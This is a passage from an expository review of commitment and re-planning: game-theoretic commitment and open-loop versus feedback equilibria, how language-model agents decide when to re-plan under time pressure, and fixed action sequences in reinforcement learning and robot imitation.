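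In the parcel exchange, only the promise needs a binding device. The first trader already wants to send an empty box if the other trader cheats, but she is also tempted to send one if he cooperates. In the extortion example, A also has to bind itself to the threat, because if B refused and contributed 1/3 in each round, A would do better to contribute 1/9 a round than to do nothing. Schelling points out that a corporation's legal "right" to be sued is useful because it lets the corporation make promises others can rely on.

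When no binding device is available, people can divide an exchange into small steps. In Schelling's example, two people each want to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does too. If one pays first, the other may not pay. If they take turns making small payments, neither risks more than one payment at a time, and each has a reason to continue so that the other will too.

### Committing to probabilities

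Sometimes the leader must remain unpredictable. If an inspector announces that she will check the north gate, smugglers will use the south gate. She can still commit in advance by announcing that she will toss a coin each morning to choose the gate, as long as she keeps the result secret until the smugglers have chosen.

Committing to probabilities can also help when the two sides aren't enemies. Conitzer's *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2016) uses the game below, in which the first number is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

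| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Without commitment, the leader plays Up because it gives the leader one more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower therefore plays Left, and both get 1. If the leader visibly commits to Down, the follower plays Right, and the leader gets 2. The leader does better still by committing to play Down with probability 51% and Up with probability 49%. The follower still prefers Right, which now gives an average of 0.51 compared with 0.49 for Left, and the leader gets 2.49 on average. As the probability of Down falls toward one half, the leader's average payoff rises toward 2.5.

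This works only if the follower doesn't see the draw. If the leader tossed a coin and then visibly committed to the result, the follower would play Left after Up, giving the leader 1, and Right after Down, giving the leader 2. Conitzer concludes that the leader has no reason to randomise over which fixed action to commit to, since it could just commit to the best one.

A computer can find the best probabilities by considering the follower's possible responses one at a time. For each response, it finds the probabilities that are best for the leader among those that make the follower prefer that response. In the example, the follower prefers Left only if Down has a probability of at most one half, and the leader can then get at most 1. If the follower prefers Right, the leader can get at most 2.5. Each of these problems is a linear program, so computers can solve large cases quickly. No equally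 fast method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium in general two-player games.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the best probabilities to commit to are also the leader's Nash equilibrium strategy, so announcing them neither helps nor hurts it. The adversary in the drifting-position example could safely announce that it would toss a coin before each push, but not how the coin landed. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proved that in two-player games more generally, a leader who can commit to probabilities does at least as well as in the Nash equilibria of the game without a leader. The leader also does at least as well as in the correlated equilibria of that game, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation. Most of the paper's conclusions fail with three or more players.

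A commitment to probabilities is harder to verify than a commitment to one action. Once the follower has chosen Right in Conitzer's game, the leader would rather play Up every time, and a single Up doesn't reveal cheating because the commitment calls for Up about half the time. Ten in a row would be suspicious, since a leader who kept the commitment would have only about a one in a thousand chance of playing them. A leader who meets the same follower only once may need to let an outside party, or a program that both sides can inspect, draw the action at random.

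### When several firms commit

Commitment can also help without a leader, if all sides fix their plans at the same time. Open-loop equilibria are based on this assumption, and economists have compared them with feedback play in several kinds of market. Who gains depends on how the firms respond to one another.

Fershtman and Kamien (1987), in *Dynamic Duopolistic Competition with Sticky Prices*, studied two firms that sell the same product. The price p is "sticky", which means that it moves only gradually towards the level that would match demand to current output. In the version that Cellini and Lambertini (2004), in *Dynamic Oligopoly with Sticky Prices*, extend to any number of firms,

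dp/dt = s(A − total output − p)

where s is the speed of adjustment and A is the price at which consumers would buy nothing. With feedback policies, firms produce less when the price falls. Each firm therefore has an extra reason to produce more now, because it will push the price down and make its rivals cut back. All the firms do this, so total output is higher and the price is lower than with fixed plans.

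Suppose there are two firms, A is 100, and producing at a rate of q costs a firm q²/2. If the firms hardly discount the future, each eventually produces 25 with fixed plans, and the price is 50. With feedback policies, each produces 28.2, and the price is 43.7. Feedback policies therefore lower the firms' profits by about 11% and raise consumers' surplus (what consumers would be willing to pay, minus what they pay) by about 27%. Cellini and Lambertini write that firms prefer the open-loop equilibrium and consumers prefer the opposite. The difference disappears as the number of firms grows without limit.

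Fershtman and Kamien also found that as price adjustment becomes almost instant, the open-loop price approaches the Cournot price, which is the price in the Nash equilibrium when firms choose quantities only once. The feedback price stays below it, which is odd because a market with almost no stickiness should behave like one with none. A later technical note in *Operations Research*, also titled *Dynamic Duopolistic Competition with Sticky Prices*, attributes this to modelling time as continuous, which leaves no way to control how far the price adjusts within each period. In the note's discrete-time version, the feedback price also approaches the Cournot price as the stickiness disappears, but the difference between plans and policies remains while prices are sticky.

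Feedback can also raise prices. *Dynamic Price Competition with Price Adjustment Costs and Product Differentiation* (Vernasca, 2003) models two firms that sell similar but not identical products and pay a cost whenever they change their prices. In the long run, open-loop prices equal those in a single round, while feedback prices are higher. With feedback, a firm that raises its price today leads its rival to charge more tomorrow, and the cost of changing prices makes it believable that the higher price will last. In this model, firms gain from being able to respond to each other and consumers lose. The difference between feedback and open-loop prices disappears as the adjustment cost tends to zero or infinity.

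In markets for natural resources, the length of the commitment affects how quickly the resource runs out. In a small example of the setting that Reinganum and Stokey studied, two firms share a deposit of size 1 for a year and sell in separate markets. A firm that sells q in a quarter gets a price of 1/√q, so its revenue is √q.

| Each firm commits for | Share of the deposit used after half a year | Each firm's revenue over the year |
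|---|---|---|
| The whole year | 50% | 1.41 |
| Half a year | 80% | 1.34 |
| One quarter | 88% | 1.25 |

If both firms fix their plans for the whole year and share the deposit equally, each can leave its share in the ground without losing any of it to the other, so it spreads its sales evenly. With shorter commitments, whatever a firm leaves at the end of a commitment period is open to both, so each takes more before the period ends. In this example, consumers lose as much over the year from the faster extraction as the firms do, because their surplus in each quarter is also √q.

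*Comparing Open-Loop with Markov Equilibria in a Class of Differential Games* proves that, for a class of games, a feedback equilibrium follows the same path as an open-loop equilibrium with a different discount rate. Using feedback therefore has an effect similar to impatience. In resource depletion, firms conserve more of the resource when they follow fixed plans than when they use feedback policies.

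### When a commitment goes wrong

A leader that commits in advance can't respond when circumstances change, but in the shared-gap game ordinary noise does it little harm if the follower can see the gap. The follower, B, corrects half of any disturbance between the rounds, so noise of variance s² adds s²/4 to the expected cost of the leader, A, and s²/2 to B's. If both agents used feedback policies, it would add 2s²/9 to each.

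A mistake about the follower is much more harmful. Suppose A commits to 1/11 a round and B turns out to be unable to do any work. The final gap is 9/11, and A's loss is 0.686. If A had known this about B from the start, it would have contributed 1/3 in each round, for a loss of 0.333. A follower may also refuse to adjust out of anger. Schelling acknowledges that the seller might withhold the house "in sheer spite".

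The advantage of committing first also gives agents a reason to commit before they have thought carefully. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, discusses this for agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences. Such agents don't care whether someone's earlier bad behavior created their options, so an opponent can gain by arranging those options first. They may therefore race to commit as early as possible, and Kokotajlo warns that committing too soon can be disastrous. In the shared-gap game, the corresponding outcome is that both agents commit and each loses 0.421.

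The race to commit first isn't inevitable, because a careful agent would see the danger of both sides committing and hold back unless it was confident of being first. But if it waits and learns that the other has already committed, its best response is to give in, so it may prefer not to find out. This makes the problem harder than the usual advice to gather information before acting suggests. It is unclear how serious the problem is for AI systems, because the argument is theoretical and depends on how well they can observe each other's commitments.

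One response is to make commitments conditional on each other. Suppose an agent commits to contribute 2/9 a round if the other has bound itself to do the same, and 1/5 otherwise. Two agents with this rule reach the joint optimum, regardless of which commits first. A rival that tries to lead with 1/11 a round incurs a loss of 0.191, so if it knows about the rule, it has no reason to race. However, against a rival that has already committed to 1/11, the agent's loss is 0.255 under the rule, compared with 0.223 if it gave in. Two such rules can also conflict if the agents disagree about what is fair, which is unlikely in a symmetric game but quite possible if one of them finds the work harder.

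Another reply is to let agents break their commitments but penalise them for it. *Commitment Tactics* (2009) analyses bargaining positions of this kind. Suppose A incurs a penalty of 0.1 if it departs from contributing 1/11 a round. This is enough to hold A to its plan as long as it expects B to respond normally. If B can't work, A finds this out after the first round, takes the penalty and contributes 5/11 in the second. Its total cost is 0.521 instead of 0.686.

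But B can pretend that it can't work. If B does nothing in the first round and A concludes that B can't work, A will contribute 5/11 in the second. B can then start work and end up with a cost of 0.103, less than half its cost as an honest follower. In Schelling's terms, any loophole that the other side can see weakens the commitment. A could close this loophole by raising the penalty above 0.264, but A would then stick to its plan even if B really couldn't work.

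An agent may also discover a possibility that it hadn't thought of when it made its commitment. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin start from "updateless" agents, which keep to the policy that looked best before they received any information. Suppose such an agent is a driver who has committed to never giving way, because she has only thought of opponents who would swerve once they knew of her commitment. She then meets one who never swerves. Under the open-minded version of the theory, she asks what she would have committed to if she had been aware of such opponents from the start, and she may give way.

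This lets her avoid some crashes, but it also gives other drivers a reason to make her think that they never swerve. *Open-minded updatelessness* proves that, in general, an agent whose awareness grows can't both always follow the policy that would have been best from the start and be safe from others who exploit what it becomes aware of.

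## How do language-model agents plan, and how often should they re-plan?

A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model writes an action, such as a database search or a click, and a program carries it out. The program may then add the result to the text the model reads before its next action. Designs differ mainly in how much the model writes before it acts and in which results it gets back. Both affect how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model reads and writes, and every token it writes takes time.

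### Four designs on one task

An office agent has to arrange a lunch meeting for eight people on Thursday. It must check their calendars, list the free rooms, book one, order the food and send the invitations. After the agent lists the rooms, someone else books the first one on the list. To compare token use and time, assume that a plan takes 60 tokens per step, a bare tool call 40 and a paragraph of reasoning 100, and that the model writes 50 tokens a second.

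The design that uses the least compute is a single full plan. The model writes all five steps at the start, in 300 tokens and 6 seconds. It has no information yet about which rooms are free, so the plan can only contain an instruction like "book the first room on the list". The model doesn't receive the results of any step, so when the booking fails, the program still orders lunch for eight people, even though they have no room.

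In ReAct, a design from 2022, the model reasons before each action and reads the result afterward. When the booking fails, it receives the error and books another room. The six actions take 840 tokens and about 17 seconds. The model also reads much more, because each call includes its whole history. If the instructions take 1,000 tokens and each result 200, it reads 11,100 tokens over the six actions, compared with 1,000 for the single plan. Storing the processed history reduces the repeated processing, as long as the agent only adds text at the end.

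Other designs separate the planner from the executor. A large model writes the plan, and a smaller, faster model turns each step into a tool call and reads the result. If a step is "book a room for eight people on Thursday", the executor can try another room by itself if the first is taken. But if every room is taken that day, the plan is wrong, and the executor can't get it fixed unless it can report back to the planner.

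An agent can also follow a full plan and ask the model for a new one only if a step fails. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026), the replanning prompt lists the steps taken so far and instructs the model to continue from the failed step. If the model lacks the information to solve the problem, the prompt instructs it to infer what is missing or choose a useful subgoal. In the lunch example, replanning the last three steps adds 180 tokens.

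| Design | Results that return to a model | Tokens written if the room is free | Tokens written if the room is taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full plan | None | 300 | 300, but there is no room |
| Reasoning before every action | All, to the same model | 700 | 840 |
| Planner and executor | All, but only to the executor | 500 | 540 |
| Plan revised after failure | Those up to the failure | 300 | 480 |

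Revising the plan after a failure looks like the best trade-off here, but it works only if a tool reports an error. If one of the guests moves her Thursday meeting after the agent has read her calendar, every step succeeds and she still can't come. Changes in a counterpart's behaviour usually produce no error either, as when a supplier learns to hold out for a higher price.

These designs date from 2022 to 2024, when researchers mostly built them by prompting models that didn't reason at length on their own. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, classify them in a single scheme. ReAct plans implicitly, one step at a time, while Plan-and-Solve has the model write and execute a plan within a single response. Reflexion adds a loop in which the model reflects on a failure and tries again. Upreti and colleagues object that such loops usually correct one local answer and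 leave the rest of the run unsupervised. They propose inserting different kinds of error into tool results to see whether an agent adapts its strategy to the error or repeats the same call.

### What a new plan is worth

ReAct in effect plans at every step, and a single full plan does so once. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, treat the frequency in between as a choice with costs and benefits. At each step the agent either writes a new plan or keeps the old one, and then picks an action. The benefit of a new plan is the expected improvement in future reward:

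A_plan(c) = E[V(c, p_new) − V(c, p_old)]

Here c is everything the agent has in its context, p_new and p_old are the two plans, and V is the reward the agent can expect if it continues with a given plan. The cost has three parts:

C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

C_tokens is proportional to the length of the plan. C_latency is the harm done by the time it takes to write. C_noise is the harm done by changing course too often, which Paglieri and colleagues model as

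C_noise = k · f · (1 − Q)

where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k is a constant. Frequent planning does little harm if the plans are good, since a competent planner will mostly confirm what it was already doing. It does more harm if each new plan contradicts the last for no good reason.

Suppose a new plan would raise the expected reward by 1. If the plan is 300 tokens long and each token costs 0.001, C_tokens is 0.3. With k = 2 and Q = 0.6, C_noise is 0.4 for an agent that plans at every other step and 0.8 for one that plans at every step. Without latency, the total cost is 0.7 for the first agent and 1.1 for the second, so the plan is worth making only for the first.

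The agent never computes any of this. During training, the reward can include an explicit penalty for the tokens in each plan, but the other two terms affect the reward only if they lower the agent's task performance. C_noise is therefore a hypothesis about why frequent planning might hurt performance, and the experiments test it only indirectly.

### Planning every k steps

Paglieri and colleagues first tested the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B without extra training. They prompted it to plan never, at every step, or every 2, 4, 8 or more steps, and ran each version from 100 random starting points. One environment was Crafter, a two-dimensional Minecraft-style survival game where the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights off creatures. The other was a graph search, where the agent moves from node to node towards a target and sees only nearby connections.

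The model did best at an intermediate planning frequency in both environments. In Crafter, it scored 0.379 when it planned every four steps, 0.349 when it planned at every step, and 0.343 when it never planned. Planning at every step generated more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps. Even planning every four steps improved the score by only about a tenth over never planning, and it took 20 times as many tokens.

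The graph search gives some idea of what goes wrong. Paglieri and colleagues counted how often the agent returned to the node it had been on two steps earlier. The agent that planned at every step did this most, as one would expect if each new plan sent it back the way it came. But the agent that never planned also backtracked a lot, so excessive planning isn't the only cause. Frequent planning also fills the model's context with text that may distract it, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of unstable plans.

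The best planning frequency depended on the model as well as the task. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model, got sharply worse in Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger one, did best on the graph search when it never planned or planned about once, at the start, perhaps because the task was too easy for it to need plans. In Crafter it did much worse when it planned at every step, though this was partly because it confused the markers around its plans with those it had learned to use for its own reasoning. These results support the claim that more planning isn't always better, but not any particular number of steps between plans.

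Models told to plan "only when necessary" tended to settle into planning always or never, so Paglieri and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to decide when to plan. They had the 70B model play 1,024 games of Crafter, planning at intervals that varied from game to game, and trained the smaller model to imitate both its plans and its actions. They then trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behavior that earns more reward over many games.

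| Agent in Crafter | When it plans | Score | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no extra training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, no extra training | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, no extra training | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, imitation and reinforcement learning | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, imitation and reinforcement learning | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |
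| 8B, reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |

The trained 8B agent scored slightly higher than the 70B model at its best planning frequency and wrote 85% fewer tokens. But the 8B agent had also practised Crafter, which the 70B model never did, so this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of planning at the right time from the benefit of practice. The two 8B agents that had both kinds of training provide better evidence. The one that could plan scored 0.387, and the one that couldn't scored 0.298. Without the imitation stage, being able to plan made the agent worse.

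A separate language model judged that, after reinforcement learning, the agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps, up from 16%, and replaced another 41% for a good reason, such as the arrival of a monster, up from 35%. When the researchers then penalized the agent for using planning tokens, it planned less and its score barely changed, so it may have internalized much of what its plans had contained.

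Both environments pause while the agent thinks, so C_latency is zero. Neither has a strategic counterpart. Crafter's creatures move and attack, but they don't learn the agent's habits or anticipate its next plan. The best re-planning frequency could be quite different against a counterpart that does.

### Longer plans in a world that stands still

A game study, by contrast, seems to support longer and fewer plans. In *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents*, Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, navigate mazes, sometimes collecting keys on the way. The models wrote 1, 5 or 10 moves at a time. The average win rate rose from 17.8% with single moves to 26.2% with five and 31.0% with ten, while the average time per move fell from 53 to 30 seconds. The study's conclusion gives the improvement as "up to 45%", but the average win rate with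 ten moves is a relative increase of nearly three quarters over single moves.

The two studies vary different things. In Crafter, an agent that plans every four steps still observes the world before every action. Its plan is advice in words, such as "find iron to the east", and it chooses each action using that advice and the latest observation, so it follows a feedback policy between plans. In the mazes, the agent makes ten moves without a new observation, so its plans are open-loop.

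Planning the whole route in advance has no inherent disadvantage in a maze, because the walls don't move and every action has a certain result. An ideal agent would do equally well planning the whole route or choosing one move at a time, as in any problem with an exact model and no randomness. The Qwen3 models are far from ideal, and writing out a whole route may help them by forcing them to check that it leads somewhere. Jiwatode and colleagues warn that moving enemies, hazards or blocked routes could make such a plan useless partway through, but they didn't test this.

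Letting the models reason at length before answering helped even more than longer plans, raising the win rate from 7.8% to 43.3%. It also raised the average time per move from half a second to 86 seconds. In a game that waits for its player, this delay slows play but does no other harm.

### When the world moves on

If a game continues while an agent thinks for three steps, the agent acts on an observation that is three steps old. This is the same delay that made the drifting position oscillate, but here the agent's own thinking causes it, and thinking more carefully makes it longer.

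*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces three games that advance after the model has written a set number of tokens, whether or not it has reached a decision. If it hasn't, the game applies a default action, such as continuing straight ahead. An agent that reasoned at length and then carried out several moves scored 0.92 out of 1 with 32,000 tokens per step, but 0.05 with 4,000. In one game of Snake, it correctly worked out that the nearest apple was a trap, but by then the snake had moved, and the agent steered it into a wall by following a plan for its old position.

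A quick agent had the opposite weakness. It answered within each step, so time pressure didn't affect it, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder.

Newer and stronger models have the same difficulty. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve frontier models on 50 games and web tasks, such as winning a live auction or buying a ticket before it sells out. The best model completed 44% while the clock ran. With high reasoning effort, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed 70% when the clock paused while it was thinking and 14% when the clock kept running.

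Some of that loss comes from slow servers, so Tang and colleagues also used a clock that advanced one second for every 64 tokens. On this clock, Claude Opus 5 completed 44% of the tasks with low reasoning effort and 30% with high effort, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model, improved from 24% to 36% with more effort. When the clock stopped during thinking, all six models in this comparison did better with more reasoning. Time pressure can therefore change which setting is best, depending on the model.

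In a game of Gomoku (five in a row), one model noted that it had ten seconds to move and then kept re-checking coordinates until it ran out of time. But responding quickly doesn't guarantee that an agent notices a change. In another task, a model closed bookings for two cancelled cruises, and one of them later reopened. The model received a screen that showed this, but it waited ten seconds and moved on without revising its plan.

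*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a slow model with a fast one. GPT-6.1 Sol took 19 seconds on average to respond. Jev, which picks from a list of options instead of writing text, took half a second. When six kinds of game paused for each decision, GPT-6.1 Sol did better in five. When the games kept running, it scored 1.5 out of 100 on average and Jev scored 13.5.

### Thinking without stopping

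One remedy is to run the planner and the executor at the same time. In Wen and colleagues' AgileThinker system, a slow model reasons over several steps of the game while a fast model chooses an action before each deadline. The fast model sees the latest state and can read the slow model's unfinished reasoning. As the time per step, measured in tokens, shrank from 32,000 to 4,000, the system's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58.

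The slow model can also write a feedback policy for later use. Wen and colleagues had a model write a short program that chose an action for each observation. This approach helped in Freeway, where the player crosses a road and a simple algorithm works. It did worse than having the model choose actions directly in Snake and in Overcooked, where the agent must coordinate with a partner in a kitchen.

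Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write its rules in words. Between games, it studied Jev's failures, tried alternatives from saved positions and wrote instructions that Jev then followed on its own. Two rounds raised Jev's average score from 13.5 to 24.2. The gain depended on practice. After one round, instructions based on the failures alone left the average at 13.1, while those that both models had tested in practice games raised it to 19.4. The same instructions improved the average scores of three other models, though not in every game.

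The most flexible remedy is to train one model to decide how long to think. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to do this in Snake and Frogger, another road-crossing game. The games kept running while the model thought. The researchers added new observations to its reasoning partway through and gradually shortened the time between game steps.

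None of the models had trained on the Frogger task. At its shortest interval, the game advanced one step for every 50 tokens a model generated. A model trained on games that waited for its move lost every time, because a car hit its character before it finished reasoning. A model that had to answer within a fixed token budget always moved in time but made a fatal mistake in 76% of games. The model with the full training won 69% of games.

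In Snake, the new observations helped most when the model had time to use them. At 200 tokens per step, they raised the score on familiar tasks from 0.56 to 0.94, but at 50 tokens only from 0.55 to 0.60. Gradually increasing the time pressure then raised the score at 50 tokens to 0.85. These results come from one small model and two simple games, and the training needs an environment whose speed the researchers can control.

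### Bold and cautious agents

Researchers studied the same trade-off long before language models existed. In 1990, Pollack and Ringuette presented a simulated world for testing it in *Introducing the Tileworld*. A robot moves around a grid that changes unpredictably while the robot decides what to do. The experimenter can adjust both the robot's strategy and how the world behaves, to test whether the right strategy depends on the surroundings.

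*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compares bold agents, which finish their current plan before considering another, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. It tests them in a simplified version of Tileworld, where holes appear and disappear and an agent scores by reaching a hole before it disappears. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time confirming plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, bold agents kept heading for holes that had gone, so cautious agents did better.

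The ideal agent would reconsider its plan exactly when doing so would change it. But it can't know that for certain without reconsidering, so it needs a way to tell, with less computation, that the plan may be out of date.

Control engineers have a sign of this kind. In event-triggered control, a controller acts only when the error passes a threshold, and otherwise leaves the system alone. The drifting position shows what this can save. Let each disturbance be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let every correction, which cancels the whole error, cost as much as a squared error of 8. If the agent corrects every k steps, the average squared error is (k + 1)/2, and the total cost per step is

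8/k + (k + 1)/2

which is lowest at k = 4. If the agent instead corrects whenever the error reaches m in either direction, it acts every m² steps on average, and the average squared error is (m² + 5)/6.

| When the agent corrects | Average steps between corrections | Average squared error | Total cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Every 4 steps | 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Every 16 steps | 16 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
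| When the error reaches 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| When the error reaches 3 | 9 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

With a threshold of 2, the agent makes as many corrections as it does at a fixed interval of four steps, but its error is much smaller because it doesn't correct when it is already near zero. With a threshold of 3, it makes fewer than half as many corrections, and its average error is still smaller than with the fixed interval.

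The agent must know the error at every step, so the method helps only if checking the error takes much less work than correcting it. In *Periodic Event-Triggered Control Based on State Feedback*, Heemels, Donkers and Teel reduce the work of checking by comparing the error with the threshold only at regular intervals. This suits language-model agents, which already receive observations at intervals. The agent can make a quick comparison after each observation and run the more compute-intensive model only if the comparison shows a large enough difference.

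### What should trigger a new plan?

The error in a position on a line is a number, but a language-model agent needs some other measure of how far the world has moved away from its plan. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) calculates a "staleness" score by comparing the current scene with the scene when the plan was made. The score combines elapsed time, the agent's own movement, and changes in surrounding objects and nearby hazards. When it reaches a threshold, the agent prompts the model for a new plan.

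Jiwatode and colleagues suggest that the planner should write conditions for abandoning its plan alongside the plan. The office agent's plan might include "stop if any guest declines". The expensive model thus specifies in advance which surprises are relevant, and a simple program can check for them. This is still a proposal, and it can cover only surprises the planner anticipated.

An agent that shares a task with a partner can re-plan in response to the partner's behavior. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) compares four rules for such an agent. The figures below are for one of the paper's settings.

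| When the agent re-plans | New plans per episode | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10 steps | 43 | 1,490 |
| When the partner finishes a subtask or holds a relevant item | 169 | 1,510 |
| When a second language model advises it | 119 | 1,480 |
| When the partner's behavior contradicts the agent's beliefs about it | 2 | 1,533 |

The rewards are similar, so the main advantage of re-planning only after a contradiction is that the agent needs far fewer plans. Results were broadly similar in other settings. Contradictions also reveal changes that produce no error message, provided the agent has formed a definite expectation of what its partner will do.

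Whether to re-plan should also depend on the time available. A new plan is useless if it arrives too late to act on, and re-planning tends to get slower during a task because the model has a longer history to read. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) therefore describes a controller that decides whether to call the planner and how many tokens and how much time to allow it. In the experiments by Schneider and colleagues, the model learned to make a similar decision without a separate controller.

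The direct tests of re-planning at fixed intervals, by learned decision and after a contradicted belief all involved either no counterpart or a cooperative partner. A rival that knows what triggers re-planning could try to set it off, or to stay just below the threshold. In the shared-gap game, A exploited B's re-planning by doing less in the first round, because B then made up part of the difference. Suppose instead that B keeps to its plan of 1/5 a round unless the remaining gap differs from the expected 0.6 by more than 0.11, and that A knows this. If A holds back a little, B doesn't react, and A's cost rises above 0.120. To make B re-plan, A would have to cut its first effort below 0.09, which would also leave it with a cost above 0.120. A therefore does best to contribute its full 1/5, though B's rule also leaves small disturbances uncorrected.

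## What have reinforcement-learning systems shown about fixed behaviour?

A language-model agent uses tokens and time to make each new plan. A reinforcement-learning system does most of its computing during training, so afterwards it can usually respond to every observation with little extra computation. Even so, fixed sequences of actions do well in several of the tasks researchers use to test such systems.

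### Playing Atari from memory

The Arcade Learning Environment lets programs play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The console had no source of random numbers, and at first the environment had none either. Each game started in the same state, and the same joystick moves always led to the same result. An agent could therefore score well by memorising a good sequence of moves and ignoring the screen.

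In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested a program called the Brute. It stores the sequences of moves it has tried in a tree, repeats the best one so far and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. They compared it with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that chooses moves based on the screen.

With "sticky actions", the game has a 25% chance at every time step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If a memorised sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that every change takes effect on time is 0.75²⁰, about 0.3%. An agent that watches the screen can see where its character has ended up and continue from there.

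| Average score | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

Without randomness, the Brute beat DQN in two of the five games. In an earlier comparison under different rules, it had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. With sticky actions, the Brute lost most of its score in every game, while DQN's scores barely changed.

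Some researchers had instead started each game with a random number of idle moves. Machado and colleagues found this too weak, because the game is still deterministic after those moves and programs like the Brute still do well. Sticky actions soon became a default setting in research software such as the *Dopamine* framework (2018).

### Walking without looking

Memorised moves fail in Atari once the timing varies, but some physical tasks are more forgiving. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, made simulated robots walk, hop and swim by moving each joint in a fixed rhythm. The target position of joint i at time t is

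qᵢ(t) = aᵢ sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ

where aᵢ is the size of the swing, bᵢ its centre and φᵢ its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θᵢ advances at one speed in one half of the cycle and at another speed in the other half. Nothing in the formula depends on the robot's state, so a computer can work out the whole movement in advance. A search algorithm tuned the dozen or so numbers for each robot.

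The rhythms did about as well overall as PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, but worse than SAC, the strongest algorithm in the comparison. In the half-cheetah task they scored 2,400, compared with 1,770 for PPO and 10,538 for SAC. They beat SAC only in the swimming task, by 356 to 240.

When one sensor became noisy or failed, SAC's performance fell quickly, while the fixed rhythms were unaffected because they don't use sensors. SAC could learn to ignore the faulty sensor if it had trained with noise, which suggests that it didn't need the sensor. Random pushes did reduce the performance of the fixed rhythms, which can't respond to a stumble.

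The researchers also transferred both methods from simulation to a real, cat-sized four-legged robot. SAC's speed fell from 0.81 metres per second to 0.04, and the rhythm's fell from 0.55 to 0.36. SAC had learned jerky movements that the real motors couldn't follow, and the researchers had deliberately left out the usual training tricks that prevent this, so the result isn't clear evidence against feedback. The rhythms also rely on a simple feedback controller in each joint, which pushes the joint towards its target position.

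The rhythms plausibly work because the robots' bodies damp small errors. Suppose the drifting position from the control examples halves at every step, so that xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ + uₖ + wₖ. An agent that does nothing then always has an error below 2, however long the task lasts, compared with a worst error of 1 for an agent that cancels each error.

### Why robots commit to several actions at once

Many robots now learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task dozens or hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to predict the person's actions from the camera images. Most of these networks use action chunking, a form of re-planning with long intervals between plans. The network outputs a sequence of actions, and the robot carries out some or all of it before the network responds to a new image.

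In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found that a two-armed robot succeeded much more often in simulated tasks when it chose its actions in chunks. The robot took 50 actions a second. In tasks such as passing a cube from one hand to the other, it succeeded 1% of the time when it chose one action at a time and 44% of the time when it chose 100 at once. The success rate was slightly lower with chunks of 200 or 400 actions, which cover most or all of the task.

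Looking less often can help a robot trained by imitation, although feedback can't hurt an agent that makes the best use of it. One reason Zhao and colleagues give for why imitators fall short of that is that small errors take the robot into situations that the person never demonstrated, where the network makes larger errors. When the network chooses actions in chunks of several at a time, it makes fewer separate decisions, so errors have fewer chances to build up.

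The other reason is that people's actions depend on more than the current image. Suppose a demonstrator always holds the gripper still for 20 steps before closing it. A network whose only input is the latest image has no information about how long the gripper has been still. In its training data, the action after such an image is nearly always "stay still", so it may never close the gripper. A chunk of 30 actions that starts during the pause includes the closing movement.

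Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested which reason matters more. They trained networks on demonstrations from programs whose actions depended only on information the networks also had. These networks did best, or nearly so, when they took a new observation after every action. When the researchers gave one of the programs human-like habits, such as hidden pauses, medium-length chunks became best again. Accumulating errors mattered mainly when there was little data. With only 100 demonstrations, even the network that imitated the simple program did best with chunks of four actions.

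If chunks mainly make up for poor memory, better memory should make them unnecessary. Zeng and colleagues tested this on two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag.

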